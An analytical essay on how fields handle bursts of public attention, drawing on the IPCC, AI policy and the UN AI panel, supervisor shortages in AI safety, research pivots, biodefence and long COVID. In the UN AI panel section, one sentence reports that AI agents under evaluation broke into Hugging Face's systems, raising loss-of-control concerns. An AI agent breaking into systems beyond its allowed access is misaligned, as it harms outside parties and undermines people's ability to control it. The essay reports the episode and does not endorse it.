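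The ozone treaties filled much of the gap. The Vienna Convention set general duties but no limits, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set dates for cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Americans wanted a climate treaty like Vienna and most Europeans wanted one like Montreal, so each side had a precedent for the position it already preferred. In spring 1992 British officials drafted a compromise that described a return to 1990 emission levels by the end of the decade without requiring it. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, according to *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change*. By then, almost four years after Hansen's testimony, public concern had been falling for more than two years.

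### What government ownership gained and cost

Ripert told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Because governments were members, their own officials had to learn the subject, which made them more willing to negotiate. Agrawala regards Ripert as a good witness because he was a diplomat from a country with little at stake. But Ripert had also chaired the IPCC committee on bringing in developing countries, so he had some reason to think well of the panel. The attendance figures are firmer evidence. The number of countries attending from outside the OECD, a group of rich countries, rose from 14 at the first full session in 1988 to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

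In return, governments got a say over the wording. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and interfere less with the underlying reports. The session that approved the first report nearly collapsed on its last night. Oil-exporting countries insisted on the word "safe" wherever the text mentioned nuclear power or energy efficiency, and the Soviet delegation wanted room for a theory that warming would be beneficial. Delegates reached a deal around dawn. Many people have since regarded the summaries as political documents, which has at times damaged their credibility.

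The procedure is also slow. In 1994 the chairman of the treaty talks, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained that the IPCC had answered his requests by pointing to its own work programme. He called this a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome", because the panel had helped to create the treaty and then would not support it.

Political control did less harm to the science than one might expect, and Agrawala suggests this was partly because so many rivals wanted influence. Several US agencies, two UN bodies and many governments were competing for it, and since none trusted the others with it, they settled on an independent scientist, Bolin, as chairman. His reputation attracted other good scientists, who made the panel harder to pressure. The science might have suffered more if one government had controlled the panel.

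### AI in 2023

When AI safety suddenly drew public attention, the field had the opposite balance, with plenty of policy ideas but no agreed assessment of the risk. Five proposals had prominent supporters in 2023.

| Proposal | Main supporters in 2023 | Taken up by the end of 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in training the most powerful systems | The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, in its March open letter | No government | No government has ordered one |
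| Licences for powerful models | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in Senate testimony in May; Senators Blumenthal and Hawley in September | Neither the US nor the EU | No licensing law in either |
| Testing before release | Researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits | The UK and US governments; EU negotiators, in a draft law | UK and US institutes still exist, under new names; EU law requires developers to evaluate the most capable models |
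| Voluntary commitments | The White House, with 7 companies in July and 8 more in September | The US; the G7, in a code of conduct | California made part of the approach law in 2025 |
| A scientific panel like the IPCC | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind; the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak | A single expert report, agreed at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park | A UN panel with 40 members |

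The proposals varied widely in how much work had gone into them. The pause letter was about a page long. It applied to systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked governments to step in if companies refused to stop, but did not explain how anybody would check. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, but said little about which systems would need one. In July a group of researchers led by Markus Anderljung published a longer design with safety standards, reporting duties and ways of enforcing them. Testing was the proposal closest to existing practice, because the group that later became METR had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it.

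The idea of a panel had been around longest. Canada and France announced an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018. In 2020 it became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser body. When Schmidt, Suleyman and Sunak revived the idea in October 2023, officials already knew roughly what it meant.

Governments mostly took steps that did not require new legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report their safety tests. The voluntary commitments needed no law at all. The EU did legislate, and could do so quickly because the European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021. Legislators who became worried about chatbots could add rules to the existing bill, as Kingdon would have predicted, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

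Detail alone did not get a proposal adopted, however. By the end of 2023 the plans for licensing were more developed than those for a panel, but governments chose the panel, which cost little and threatened nobody's business. The five cases don't show whether governments adopted proposals because they were ready or because they were convenient, since nearly all the adopted proposals were both fairly easy to carry out and easy for companies to accept.

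### A panel without the governments

After Bletchley, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the expert report, which appeared in full in January 2025. The UN General Assembly did not establish its counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, until 26 August 2025, and the panel first met in March 2026, 29 months after the proposals of October 2023. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

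This time governments made the panel independent. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and do not need approval from the UN or its member states for what they write. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how this came about in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel, but the richer countries strongly opposed it. In the 1980s, by contrast, the US government had insisted on government involvement.

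The gain is speed. IPCC reports come out every six or seven years, while the AI panel must report every year and can publish short briefs in between. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel published a brief on the episode on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the brief as finding that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. A body that needed every government to approve each line could hardly have finished by then.

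But the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry. The resolution that set it up does not say how the panel should decide on its own rules. The Council on Foreign Relations article treats these as open risks. Another risk is that governments will lose interest, as they did with the advisory group of 1986. That group also consisted of experts serving as individuals, and it faded because no government regarded the results as its own. The AI panel is better placed, since the General Assembly appointed its members and its reports feed a regular dialogue among governments. It is harder to say whether officials will learn the subject from reports they did not help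 produce, as Ripert thought they had from the IPCC's.

### When the ready proposal is a bad one

Officials in a hurry who take whatever is available may end up stuck with something poor, and the climate case gives this objection some support. The ozone treaties dealt with a few chemicals whose makers could switch to substitutes, whereas carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything an economy does. Usher told Agrawala that the ozone experience could not be repeated, because politics had caught up with ozone only gradually, while climate change "was born in politics". The Toronto target shaped years of negotiation although nobody had studied it properly. Even the IPCC's broad scope was partly due to chance. N. Sundararaman, a US official on loan to WMO who helped to draft its resolution, had started his career on an American assessment that covered science, impacts and responses together, and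 thought this was the right approach.

Something similar happened with AI. Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. This was a convenient measure in 2023, when the amount of computing used in training was a fair guide to what a model could do. President Trump revoked the order, but California used the same number in its 2025 law, and the EU adopted a similar threshold of 10^25. Since then, developers have made models more capable partly by letting them compute for longer while they answer, which a count of training calculations does not include.

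Still, governments that reject a flawed proposal during a burst of attention seldom get a better one soon afterwards. They may get nothing, or something improvised, and the improvised advisory group was a worse design than any of the prepared proposals that governments adopted. Some early choices can also be revised. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. The IPCC reorganised its working groups in 1992, and by 1997 it was answering negotiators' questions with short papers that took about six months.

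The features that last are those that give somebody a veto. In 1997 Agrawala proposed that a large majority of governments should be enough to approve the IPCC's summaries, so that one or two could no longer hold up the rest. Any government that agreed to this would have given up its own veto. Governments still approve the summaries by consensus, which has become harder to reach as climate change has become more politicised.

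## Training and supervising new people

A small field goes into a burst of attention with roughly the senior people it already has, and they have to train everybody else. Unlike a proposal, which specialists can write years before anybody wants it, trained colleagues need salaries and something to work on in the meantime.

Newcomers can learn most of the facts of a subject from books and courses, but they usually need an experienced colleague to tell them that a planned experiment cannot answer its question, or that a surprising result isn't worth pursuing. This supervision takes hours every week, and one person can do it well for only a few trainees at a time.

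### How fast supervisors can multiply

Let S be the number of senior researchers in a field, meaning people who can supervise others. Each of them trains m juniors over T years, and a share r of those juniors stay and become senior themselves. At the end, the field has its original S seniors plus another S × m × r, so:

S after T years = S × (1 + m × r)

Suppose a field has 100 seniors, each trains three juniors over four years, and half of the juniors stay. The 150 who stay bring the field to 250 seniors, which is growth of about 26% a year.

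Growth of 26% a year would be high for most organisations, but it doesn't help a field during a two-year burst, because nobody who starts training when the burst begins will finish before it ends. The field can still gain seniors in that time from people who started training before the burst, when few people outside the field cared about it. If the 300 trainees had started at even intervals, about 75 would finish each year and half of them would stay, which adds about 75 seniors in two years.

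The number of applicants does not appear in the formula. Once 300 suitable people have applied, further applicants only allow the seniors to choose more carefully, which might raise r a little. Changes to the other quantities matter more:

| Change to the example | Seniors after one round of training | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 26% |
| Each senior trains 4 juniors | 300 | 32% |
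| Three quarters of the juniors stay | 325 | 34% |
| Training takes 3 years | 250, a year sooner | 36% |

The example is optimistic in assuming that no senior retires or leaves, that all of them supervise, and that every junior who stays becomes a competent supervisor. But it also treats all recruits as beginners, which is pessimistic because some arrive half-trained from other fields.

### Growth as an infection

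Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, instead adapted a model from epidemiology, on the theory that a new idea spreads between researchers somewhat as a virus does. They fitted it to six fields. The model has four groups. S now stands for the susceptible, who might take up the subject. E is the exposed, who are learning it but have not yet published on it. I is the infected, who publish on it and can pass it on, and R is the recovered, who have stopped. N is the total of all four.

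- dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N
- dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N
- dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Each equation gives the rate at which a group grows or shrinks. Λ is the growth rate of the whole population, which adds new possible recruits. β measures how readily contact with an active researcher turns a possible recruit into an apprentice. Apprentices start publishing at the rate κ, so 1/κ is the average length of an apprenticeship. ρ accounts for repeated contact with active researchers, which can shorten the apprenticeship. Researchers drop the subject at the rate γ, so they stay active for 1/γ years on average. β/γ is the number of people one researcher brings in over that time if most possible recruits are still available.

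Bettencourt and colleagues searched publication databases for each subject, counted the authors year by year, and adjusted the quantities until the curve matched those counts. The last column below comes from a separate finding that the number of new papers in a year rises as a fixed power of the number of new authors.

| Field | β (a year) | Apprenticeship (years) | Time active (years) | β/γ | Papers when new authors double |
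|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | × 2.4 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | × 2.2 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | × 1.7 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | × 1.8 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | × 2.5 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | × 2.6 |

H5N1 research is the closest of the six to a small field receiving sudden attention. It began in earnest after the first human cases, in Hong Kong in 1997, and larger outbreaks in the years just before the study brought in many more people. It also has the shortest apprenticeship, probably because many newcomers already knew other influenza viruses.

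Early on, almost everyone is still a possible recruit, so S is close to N. If ρ is also zero, as it was for H5N1, the number of active researchers grows at a steady rate g that satisfies (g + κ)(g + γ) = βκ. With the fitted values, growth is about 45% a year. If the apprenticeship took four years and nothing else changed, it would be about 23%.

The two models differ on what happens when attention suddenly rises. In the infection model, an apprentice takes up none of the researcher's time, so each researcher could have fifty. More publicity means more contacts and more apprentices, and growth slows only when potential recruits run out. In the supervision model, publicity brings in applicants whom nobody has time to train.

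Bettencourt and colleagues expected long relationships between students and advisers to matter, so they included ρ. It came out at or near zero for most of the fields, with prions the clear exception. They concluded that persistent contact might not be essential, or that they needed another way of modelling it. This counts somewhat against the idea that supervision sets the limit. However, they counted anyone who had published on a subject as an active researcher, and a person who co-writes one paper on cosmic strings and moves on after seven months has not become a supervisor. The model also has nine adjustable quantities for each field (five rates and four starting populations), so a close fit to one smooth curve is not very strong evidence for it.

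The differences between fields fit the supervision model more easily. The two purely theoretical subjects have the highest β, and prions and nanotubes, which need laboratories, have the lowest. Bettencourt and colleagues remark that mastering a pencil-and-paper technique is different from building and running a lab.

Publication counts give mixed evidence about quality. Research on prions and bird flu grew partly because of health scares, and in both fields papers per new author fell as more people joined. Nanotubes and quantum computing also had plenty of money and media attention, but their newcomers published more papers each as their numbers grew.

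### Counting the AI safety field

In 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* made the original count of people working in AI safety. It estimated about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy, based on a list of organisations, their staff pages, and answers from some of their staff. One reader checked the non-technical list and thought 55 was closer. The same exercise in September 2025 gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the field at a few dozen people in 2017.

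The technical side doubled in three years, or 26% a year, which matches the invented example only by coincidence. The counts include juniors, so the number of seniors may have grown more slowly. The non-technical side grew fivefold, or more if the sceptical reader was right about 2022.

There is no equally broad count for 2026, and narrower counts depend heavily on how they define the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that about 373 people worked on safety at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their staff. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count had found 25. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time AI safety jobs, almost as many people as the 2025 count found in the entire field.

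Published research has grown much faster than any of these headcounts. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Most of the recent papers came from researchers with no visible link to the field's organisations or funders, so a field can gain papers from people its senior researchers did not train. It is harder to tell whether those people will go on to supervise others in AI safety.

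### A shortage of supervisors

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs a well-known fellowship for new AI safety researchers. Many said they had more promising juniors than they could supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because a bad hire would take up time they can't spare. Some complained that a three-month fellowship is too short to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close guidance.

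Some larger organisations had a different problem. They had the capacity to grow, but their own rules on headcount stopped them.

Teichman describes the study as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field. It did fewer interviews about policy than about technical work. MATS had published a similar study in 2024 but had not formally checked how well that one held up.

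With at least 2,000 people coming through the fellowships in 2026, the shortage of supervisors is plausible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though the share at other programmes may well be lower. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed and each supervisor took three, the field would need about 530 supervisors for one year's graduates, which is roughly half of everyone in the 2025 count, junior or senior.

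Short programmes can train more people because they ask less of each mentor. One reader estimated that MATS had about 6 mentors for 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. Introductory courses can reach far more people, and BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 with a team of seven. A field can therefore expand early training without adding many mentors or staff, but more people then compete for the years of supervised training that follow.

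Managers are also scarce. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes have to manage whether or not they are good at it. In one of its examples, a policy fellowship drew thousands of applications in one round, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Research managers, who keep researchers' projects on track, could help. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so they could take over part of a senior researcher's job, but organisations find them hard to recruit.

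For policy jobs, Teichman's interviewees wanted people who had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make rules. People learn much of this on the job, through internships and mentors in government, so the field depends on supervisors there as well as its own. The evidence here is weaker because it comes from a handful of interviews, and the most thorough public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023.

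Nearly everyone who reports these shortages benefits if others believe them. MATS needs donations to run its programme and asked for them in its interview report. 80,000 Hours encourages people to take up recruiting and training others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches much the same conclusion about supervisors as MATS, but largely because it relies on the MATS interviews. Still, the main finding is awkward for MATS, whose business is producing junior researchers, and this makes it a little more believable. The recommendations suit MATS better, since they include longer trial periods and standard assessments by fellows' mentors. A survey of how many juniors each senior supervises would be more useful than another round of interviews.

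### Public health students after 2020

American schools of public health were much better placed to expand than a small field is. The country had more than 150 accredited schools and programmes, and students usually finish the main professional degree, the Master of Public Health (MPH), in one or two years.

Applications to public health degree programs had been flat or falling before the pandemic. *Interest in public health degrees jumps in wake of pandemic* (Warnick, 2021) reported that they were 23% higher in March 2020 than a year earlier. By March 2021 the number of applicants had risen another 40%, to more than 24,000. Brown University enrolled 70 MPH students in autumn 2020, up from 41, according to KFF Health News. Over the next year its applications rose from 437 to 948, and it hired staff to cope (*MPH program applications have doubled since onset of COVID-19 pandemic*, The Brown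 Daily Herald, 2022).

Jemar Bather and colleagues analysed MPH applications from 2015 to 2023 and found an immediate 38% jump when the pandemic began, according to *New Research Article Examines COVID-19's Impact on Interest in MPH Programs* from ASPPH, the national association of public health schools. Application rates then fell significantly while the pandemic was still going on.

Students who applied in spring 2021 started that autumn and mostly graduated in 2022 or 2023. According to Think Global Health's *Public Health Backlash Hurts Master's Program Enrollment*, the number of people earning a master's degree in public health rose from about 18,000 in 2020 to 21,500 in 2023, then slipped to about 20,000 in 2024. Public concern about the coronavirus had already collapsed by the 2023 peak. The 19% rise in graduates was about half the rise in applicants between the two Marches. The comparison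 is loose because many applicants never enrol, but the schools clearly did not turn the whole surge into graduates.

MPH enrolment then fell by 15% in the 2024–25 academic year. Heather Krasna, who studies the public health workforce at Columbia University, called the job market facing the class of 2025 one of the worst she had seen. About a quarter of the usual employers, including every federal agency, stayed away from Columbia's careers fair, and new graduates were competing with experienced staff who had lost their jobs in government cuts. In the simple model, a field that trains people quickly may still lose them if r falls just as they finish.

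The number of epidemiologists working in the US rose from 7,500 in May 2020 to 11,460 in 2025, so the training effort was not all wasted. But a student who earned a master's degree in 2023 would still need years of practice before leading a state's response to an outbreak, and somebody would have to supervise that practice.

### Other calls on senior people's time

A burst of attention also takes up supervisors' time. Parliamentary committees and reporters want witnesses and quotations from recognised names, so their requests go to a few people, who are often the ones trainees most want to work with. An hour of testimony takes days of preparation, and contributing to assessments like the IPCC's takes far longer.

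Suppose that 30 of the 100 seniors in the example stop supervising because of such requests. If they stop for all four years, the other 70 train 210 juniors, 105 of them stay, and the field ends up with 205 seniors instead of 250. If they stop only for a two-year burst and train half as many people as they otherwise would, the field ends up with about 228.

Taking senior researchers off supervision to advise officials could still be the right choice. A trainee who starts during the burst will not be ready to help before it ends, whereas a few days with the officials designing a new agency might influence it for decades. If a field expects only one burst, it would do well to send its best people to the ministries. If it expects another in three to five years, as the climate and AI cases suggest it might, it would need those trainees by then. However, seniors may not notice the missing trainees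 for four years, though they notice a minister's unanswered request within days.

Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. Schools of public health joined the response to COVID-19 in 2020 while applications were surging. *A school of public health responds to the pandemic*, a case study from Washington, DC, describes one school's part in that response. Warnick reports that Johns Hopkins prepared for its larger intake by putting students into smaller advising groups so that they could see a faculty member more often. That helps students, but it takes more of the faculty's time unless the school has more faculty to share the work.

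Choosing recruits takes far less time than supervising them. Fellowships that receive thousands of applications complain about the workload, but at five minutes per application and a 3% acceptance rate, reviewers spend under three hours for each person they admit, while supervision lasts years. The field is also short of grantmakers.

### What AI tools change

AI tools could ease the limit by saving senior people some time. Teichman's interviewees described AI agents that write entire software features on their own, and said that senior engineers get much more out of them than juniors. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI code, while juniors often accept it and build what the MATS report calls "spaghetti code", which somebody then has to rewrite.

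Many of the organisations therefore expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to choose research directions and check results. Each senior could then do more research, but it would be harder to become a senior. Newcomers have traditionally developed judgement by doing the routine work. Cohen and Levinthal argue that people learn through long, intensive practice, which suggests that watching an AI do the work is a poor substitute. If employers took on fewer juniors and r fell from a half to a quarter, the example field would have 175 seniors after four years, and its growth would drop from 26% to 15% a year.

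The interviews record people's impressions of the tools they were using in late 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since then. The tools might also shorten training, if juniors can ask an AI questions that would otherwise wait until a supervisor was free. Cutting training from four years to three would raise growth to 36%, but would still produce no new seniors within a two-year burst. The change would be larger if AI systems could judge research well enough to supervise trainees themselves, because the number of juniors a field could train would no longer depend on how many seniors it had.

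## Bringing in researchers from other fields

A field that cannot train beginners during a two-year burst of attention can still recruit experienced researchers from other fields. An experienced virologist or statistician already knows how to run a project and supervise a student, and mostly needs to learn the new subject. This is probably why newcomers to H5N1 bird flu research started publishing much sooner than newcomers to cosmology.

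Researchers from other fields already have jobs and reputations in their own subjects. Somebody has to persuade them to move, and their first work in the new field may be weaker than the work they would have done in their old one. The old field also loses their contribution.

### The price of a change of topic

Most grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) go to projects that scientists propose themselves. Sometimes the agency instead sets aside money, typically $2–3 million, for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate what scientists want in return for changing research topics.

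He first needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. He compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives any two texts, a and b, a similarity score:

- Sim(a, b) = the sum, over all topics j, of w(j, a) × w(j, b)
- w(j, a) = λ(j, a) × √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) measures how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, a) rises with the number of times the topic appears in text a. Two texts therefore score highly when both often mention a topic that few other documents mention.

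To study who applied, Myers then matched potential applicants with calls, which gave him 20.2 million pairs. On average, a given scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of answering a given call. To compare the effects of similarity and money, he measured both in standard deviations, which show how widely values typically spread around their average. In one version of his model, the chance of applying rose by 17.5 in 10,000 when a scientist's work was one standard deviation closer to the topic, but by only 4.1 in 10,000 when the call offered one standard deviation more money. This version allows for the competition a scientist expects, since a call offering more money draws more applicants and lowers everyone's odds.

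From these two effects, Myers concludes that scientists would need to expect about four times as much NIH funding before they would accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. His example is a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The team would need to expect about four times as much funding for the HIV-related project to be indifferent between the two, though most outsiders would hardly consider that project a change of subject.

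The dollar equivalent is less settled. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, an article for general readers, Myers gave about $4 million for a 30% change. The published abstract has no dollar figure. The estimate may also be somewhat high for a fashionable subject. NIH staff told Myers they used calls partly to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and if scientists had already been avoiding those topics, part of the money was compensation for working on an unattractive subject.

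Funding calls mostly attract people who were nearly working on the topic already. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call's topic had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile did. Officials can get more applicants by writing a broader call, but then fewer of those applicants have to change what they work on. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call that covered many dangerous pathogens.

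Applicants for targeted grants were unusually productive, and Myers thinks this may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. In an appendix, he compares grants by the prestige of the journals in which winners later published. A targeted grant raised this measure by about 16% and an open grant by about 8%, though the gap could be due to chance. After he adjusted for differences between the applicants and their projects, and compared people within the same funding competition, both figures were about 7%. This fits his view that the advantage of targeted grants comes from who applies.

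Applicants who won grants published more than comparable applicants who lost, and on subjects closer to the funding call, but both effects faded after four to five years. They lasted longer than most of the bursts of attention described earlier, but if attention returned in year six, a funder might have to pay researchers to change direction again.

Making the grants bigger or longer would probably not help much. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how hypothetical grants of random size and length would change their research. Realistic changes in size or length shifted the chance of choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made professors more inclined to build on their existing work and less inclined to explore. These are survey answers, so they may not match what professors would do with real money.

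### The pivot penalty

Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to move. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Ryan Hill and colleagues, examines what happens to their work when they do. The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

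"The Pivot Penalty in Research" measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited before. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. This gap appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the decades.

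Researchers might change topic because their careers are going badly, and those troubles, rather than the move, could explain their lower impact. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied events that forced researchers to change topic. When a journal retracted a paper that other researchers relied on, some of those researchers had to find new topics, and their impact was lower too.

COVID-19 was a much larger shock. Researchers from every field began studying the disease in 2020, often moving unusually far from their previous work. Papers on COVID-19 were heavily cited, but those by researchers who had moved furthest did markedly worse than the others. Working with new co-authors did not remove the penalty. Although demand for answers was very high, specialists still gained much more from it than researchers from distant fields.

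A field can benefit from newcomers even if their papers are less likely to have high impact. Suppose a field has 100 insiders, 300 people join from distant fields, and everyone writes one paper. At the rates above, the insiders would produce about 7.4 high-impact papers and the newcomers about 6.6, nearly doubling the total. This calculation treats the two groups' papers as equally useful and ignores the time insiders spend advising newcomers and reviewing their work. It also measures impact by citations, which may be a poor guide to whether a paper helps a minister make a decision.

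By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) covers the records of more than 14,000 physicists and reports that those who had changed direction more were more likely to gain citations. Moving to a hot field did not fully explain the gain, and changing direction made no clear difference to how much they published. Both results can be right, because Hill and colleagues examined how a paper fares when it departs from its author's earlier work, whereas the physics study compared how individuals' performance changed along with their direction. Scientists who do well after moving may also be more likely to leave a record long enough to study. When a field needs results quickly, the penalty on newcomers' first papers matters more than the eventual gain.

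Changing disciplines is also associated with worse outcomes early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed people applying for doctorates in disciplines different from their earlier training. The average change of discipline was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, less than one percentage point on a base rate of 15%. Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation rate. Universities presumably admit the most promising switchers, so the true disadvantage of switching may be larger.

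### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The US government then greatly increased spending on biodefence, research on germs an attacker might use. Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH's total budget was also nearing the end of a planned doubling.

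NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives the institute's own figures, by fiscal year:

| Year | Biodefence budget ($ million) | Biodefence project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (estimated) | 1,658 | 887 | 3,280 |

Four years was too short to train enough new microbiologists for 792 extra grants, so many of the recipients must have come from other work. Some may have barely changed their research. NIAID points out that before 2003 it paid for studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget, and afterwards it counted many of them as biodefence.

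On 4 March 2005, the journal *Science* published an open letter of protest organised by Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. Its 758 signatories said that NIH grants on the main bioweapons agents had risen from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 since 2001. Over the same periods, they said, grants on the harmless bacteria that biologists use as models had fallen from 490 to 289, and grants on other disease-causing microbes from 627 to 457. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists then joined the criticism, and that the NIH's director agreed to meet the organisers.

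NIAID replied that the biodefence money was additional and would otherwise have gone to another department. It also objected that the letter compared a period of five years with one of four years and four months. The periods did differ in length, but the number of grants a year still fell by about 32% for the model bacteria and 16% for the other microbes. A stronger objection is that the signatories counted grants from only four of the NIH's review panels, while at least 21 panels handled work on bacterial physiology.

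The institute's totals show that other research kept its funding. But the number of project grants of all kinds grew by 830 between 2001 and 2005, and biodefence accounted for 792 of them. The signatories had an interest in the outcome because they received and reviewed these grants. Their fears for basic bacteriology were probably exaggerated but had some basis.

When asked whether researchers were abandoning other microbes for biodefence, NIAID more or less welcomed the idea. It argued that scientists always carry knowledge into new subjects, as influenza researchers did when the SARS virus emerged, and that biodefence shares methods with research on other microbes. Both points help explain why biodefence could grow so quickly, since bacteriologists did not, in Myers's terms, have to move far from their existing work.

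The new money bought fewer papers per dollar, however. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted 17 papers on anthrax for each million dollars of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. For Ebola the number fell from 14 to 6. It fell less sharply, from 26 to 17, for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium outside the new security rules. Dias and colleagues admitted that their data were soft. The rules raised costs, secure laboratories are expensive, and work on vaccines and drugs may not lead to many papers. Newcomers' inexperience may also have contributed, but these figures do not isolate its effect.

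### Long COVID and the field that was already there

Microbiologists objected to biodefence because it drew people away from their subject. With long COVID, specialists complained that newcomers had taken over their field.

Many people who caught COVID-19 had symptoms such as fatigue and poor concentration for months afterwards. In December 2020 Congress gave the NIH $1.15 billion to study the problem (Vastag, 2025, *Centering Patients in Long COVID Research*), and the NIH used it to launch a programme called RECOVER. A small field had already spent almost 40 years studying a similar condition, myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a serious illness that often follows an infection. Health Rising, a website about ME/CFS, describes this field as the only one that has studied an illness that follows infection for so long.

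Critics say the NIH spent its long Covid money on people who knew nothing about post-infectious illnesses. Todd Davenport, who studies ME/CFS at the University of the Pacific, said in MuckRock's *Underwhelming* that scientists in RECOVER, the NIH's long Covid program, had "parachuted into post-infectious illness" and hadn't done the reading. RECOVER planned to test exercise as a treatment, although people with ME/CFS often get worse after exertion. By April 2023 the NIH had not enrolled any patients in a trial of a long Covid treatment, according to MuckRock's *The NIH has poured $1 billion into long Covid research*.

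The criticism is mostly fair, but "left out" is too strong. The patients' group #MEAction (2023) acknowledged that ME/CFS specialists sat on RECOVER's advisory committees, but complained that the NIH had ignored their advice. Some specialists later had larger roles. According to the NIH, Suzanne Vernon, of a Utah centre that specialises in ME/CFS, led a study of more than 13,000 RECOVER participants that found more cases of the illness after COVID-19. The ME/CFS field also could not have run the programme alone. Health Rising, which blames the NIH for decades of neglect, says the neglect left so few researchers and doctors to call on that almost everyone the agency funded was bound to be new to the subject.

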